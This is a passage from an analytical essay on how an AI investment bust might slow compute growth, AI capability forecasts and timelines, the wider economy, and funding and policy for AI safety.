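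| After five years | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 3,125-fold | 243-fold | 760,000-fold | 70 |
| Only compute slows | 3.7-fold | 243-fold | 900-fold | 35 |
| Algorithms slow too | 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 37-fold | 19 |

In the last case, the index gains about 5 points in the first year and fewer than 3 in the fifth, and the pace eventually settles at about a sixth of today's. Actual progress could well be faster, because researchers also contribute insight and could learn to get more from small experiments. The calculation also leaves out any help from AI systems that do research.

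Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted a similar model to real data in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They also assume that research depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out self-sustaining progress from automated research. They observe that until 2025, time horizons and the compute OpenAI used for research and training both grew at steady exponential rates. In their model, this is possible only if the time horizon is a fixed power of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

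Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in training compute but little in method. A single slope fitted both families fairly well: with ten times the compute, models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

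The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when compute growth slows.

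The result changes little if researchers also contribute to progress. In that version of the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, even though the company keeps hiring. The result depends much more on how returns to compute change with scale. If they flatten slightly at larger scales, as they showed some signs of doing in the biggest models, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

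These dates are out of date because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons double every seven months, while recent estimates are closer to four. Starting from METR's estimate of a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, the faster pace would bring month-long tasks within reach around the middle of 2027. A slowdown after that would not delay this milestone, but it could still greatly delay year-long tasks or more reliable systems. However, OpenAI's projection is of an orderly slowdown at a company that expects to keep growing, and a bust could start earlier and be more severe.

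In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, partly because companies would invest more in algorithms. That seems reasonable if chips or electricity run short while money is plentiful. Such a shift is much less likely after a bust, when the same investors would be spending less on both compute and algorithms.

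### A pause, a slow advance or a stall

If the problem is mainly financial, growth might resume after a few years. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, AI would make as much progress in a three-year slowdown as it now makes in about 11 months. If growth then immediately returned to its old rate, AI would be about two years behind where it would have been without the slowdown. That delay would be small for most purposes, though large for a company with debts to repay.

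If spending stays level instead, AI could improve slowly for a long time. Gains that would take five years at today's pace would take about 10 if algorithms kept improving as fast as before, and about 27 if algorithmic progress slowed too. Customers might hardly notice at first, because companies would keep making existing capabilities cheaper and building better products around them.

Progress would stall only if present methods stopped producing much improvement even with more compute. INET's article argues that this has already happened and that scaling language models is a dead end, largely because it expects such models to always make factual errors. The large gains on difficult tests in 2026 are strong evidence that scaling has not reached a dead end so far, though they can't rule one out later. A stall would last until researchers found a new method, and there is no good way to predict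 how long that would take.

| What to watch | Pause | Slow advance | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for chips and grid connections | Recover within a few years | Stay roughly level | Stay low, or rise without much effect |
| Index points per doubling of effective compute | About the same as now | About the same as now | Close to zero |
| Price of a fixed capability | Keeps falling | Keeps falling | May keep falling while records stand still |
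| Likely source of the next big gain | Larger training runs | Many small improvements | A new method, perhaps tested cheaply at first |

Data centre orders would show the difference between a pause and a slow advance earlier than new models could, because data centres take years to build. A stall would be harder to recognise. It might take two years or more, because a capability index with a margin of error of several points can't easily distinguish a gain of 3 points a year from none. Outsiders would also need to know how much compute companies were using. If a major company disclosed that a much larger training run had produced almost no gain, that would be better evidence of a stall than a year of flat scores across an industry short of money.

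The bust itself would be weak evidence of which path AI was on. Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that investors can't buy shares in AI progress, only in particular companies and assets. The cut in research that followed would be a much better reason to expect slower progress than the fall in share prices.

### Transformative AI soon or much later

The long delay in the slow-advance case leads to a common argument about when transformative AI will arrive. Inputs are now growing unusually fast and probably can't keep doing so much beyond 2030, so each year now brings as much progress as several years would afterwards. If transformative AI doesn't arrive during this period, it may take decades.

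Forecasts cover both possibilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* depicted AI taking over AI research in 2027, well within the period of rapid growth. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In July 2026, the community forecast on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one.

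The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, their median forecast is 2050, and the median among superforecasters is 2047. The experts give a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive before 2100, and half of that gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's standard for AGI is demanding. AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it could transform the economy well before then.

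These medians can't confirm the argument, because they don't show how the probability changes over time. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, if it hasn't already, and a 2% chance in each year after that. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is then 34%, and the median is in 2044. If the chance from 2027 to 2030 is 16% a year instead, the median moves to the end of 2030. Two forecasters with fairly similar views could therefore give medians 14 years apart.

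A median of 2050 also does not mean that 2050 is an especially likely date. In the first example, arrival in any single year around 2044 is very unlikely. A better test would be to ask forecasters for the probability of arrival in each year and see whether it peaks before 2030 and then drops, as the argument implies.

The argument is strongest if capability depends mostly on accumulated compute and research, and weaker if the missing piece is one good idea. That idea could come at any time, and researchers after a bust would still have far more chips to test it on than AlexNet's creators had in 2012. Automated research could also keep progress fast after human research budgets stopped growing. "Now or much later" reasonably describes the consequences of slower growth in inputs, but it is too strong a claim because no one knows where the next important method will come from.

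### Recession and recovery

The economist Paul Krugman thinks a recession would almost surely follow if AI is a bubble and it bursts, though he does not try to settle whether it is one. He is much less sure how deep the recession would be, but leans towards thinking it would be worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom. Even if it were short and shallow, he expects unemployment would stay high for several years, because recoveries from burst bubbles tend to be slow. He also doubts that governments would do enough to prevent the damage.

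The boom is large enough that a bust could plausibly cause a recession. The four largest spenders' capital expenditure equals about 2.2% of American output, so halving it would remove demand equal to about 1.1% of output. The direct fall in American output would be smaller, because many of the chips are imported. Lower share prices could deepen the fall by making households spend less, and banks with losses on data centres might lend less to everyone else. But Krugman bases his forecast mainly on earlier bubbles, and the slow recoveries he describes may not apply if the largest AI companies can absorb their losses.

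INET's article is more pessimistic, claiming that AI investment may not pay for itself even without a crash. It calculates from one estimate of productivity growth that AI will add $2.9 trillion to American output between 2025 and 2035, compared with $4.5 trillion of investment, both in 2017 dollars. The calculation leaves out everything AI adds after 2035, which matters if companies need years to learn how to use AI. The investor Ruchir Sharma, quoted in The Week, expects the damage from a bust to be "severe but not permanent".

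If the economy recovered slowly, as in Krugman's scenario, a pause in AI would be less likely to be short. Companies with weak sales have less money for new software, and investors who have just lost money on data centres may be reluctant to pay for more. But interest rates often fall in a recession, which would make borrowing for new projects cheaper. The four largest companies could also recover before the rest of the economy if their other businesses stayed profitable.

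### More time for safety, with less money

Slower progress would give researchers and governments longer to prepare for dangerous AI. The extra time could matter most where protection depends on physical work. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people still have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to every patient. Several more years would give governments time to build factories and supply networks before AI made such threats more serious.

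Safety research could lose funding at the same time. *What happens if we have another AI winter* cites Todd's observation that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. It also warns that people who had called for caution might look like alarmists who believed the industry's exaggerations. Funding from AI companies would be at risk too, because a company under financial pressure might see safety research as easier to cut than product development.

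A reply to *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts, what would you do?* suggests that unemployed AI researchers could take up safety work. A few might, but many would do so only if someone could pay them, so donors who want to hire after a crash would need savings that don't fall with AI shares.

The political effects are harder to predict. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would distract AI executives, turn journalists against them and create an opportunity to restrict their companies. *What happens if we have another AI winter* predicts that new rules would become harder to pass because AI would seem less urgent. Both could happen, with public anger giving way to indifference. After the dotcom crash and a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened rules on corporate accounting and had little to do with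 internet technology. An AI crash could similarly lead to rules about data-centre debt but change little about how dangerous models are tested.

A long quiet period could also end suddenly. Suppose the largest training run uses 5% of the world's AI compute when the bust comes. If someone later found a method worth scaling up, and most of the remaining chips were idle or cheap to rent, a company could in principle increase its training compute up to 20-fold without building anything. That equals nearly two years of growth at today's rate of fivefold per year. Companies could also run many copies of the resulting model immediately.

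If the new method came ten years after the bust, a company would need new chips but might not have to wait for a grid connection. Governments that had relaxed because progress looked slow could then have only months to respond. The years of slow progress would help most if governments used them to set up testing and reporting rules before anyone found the new method.
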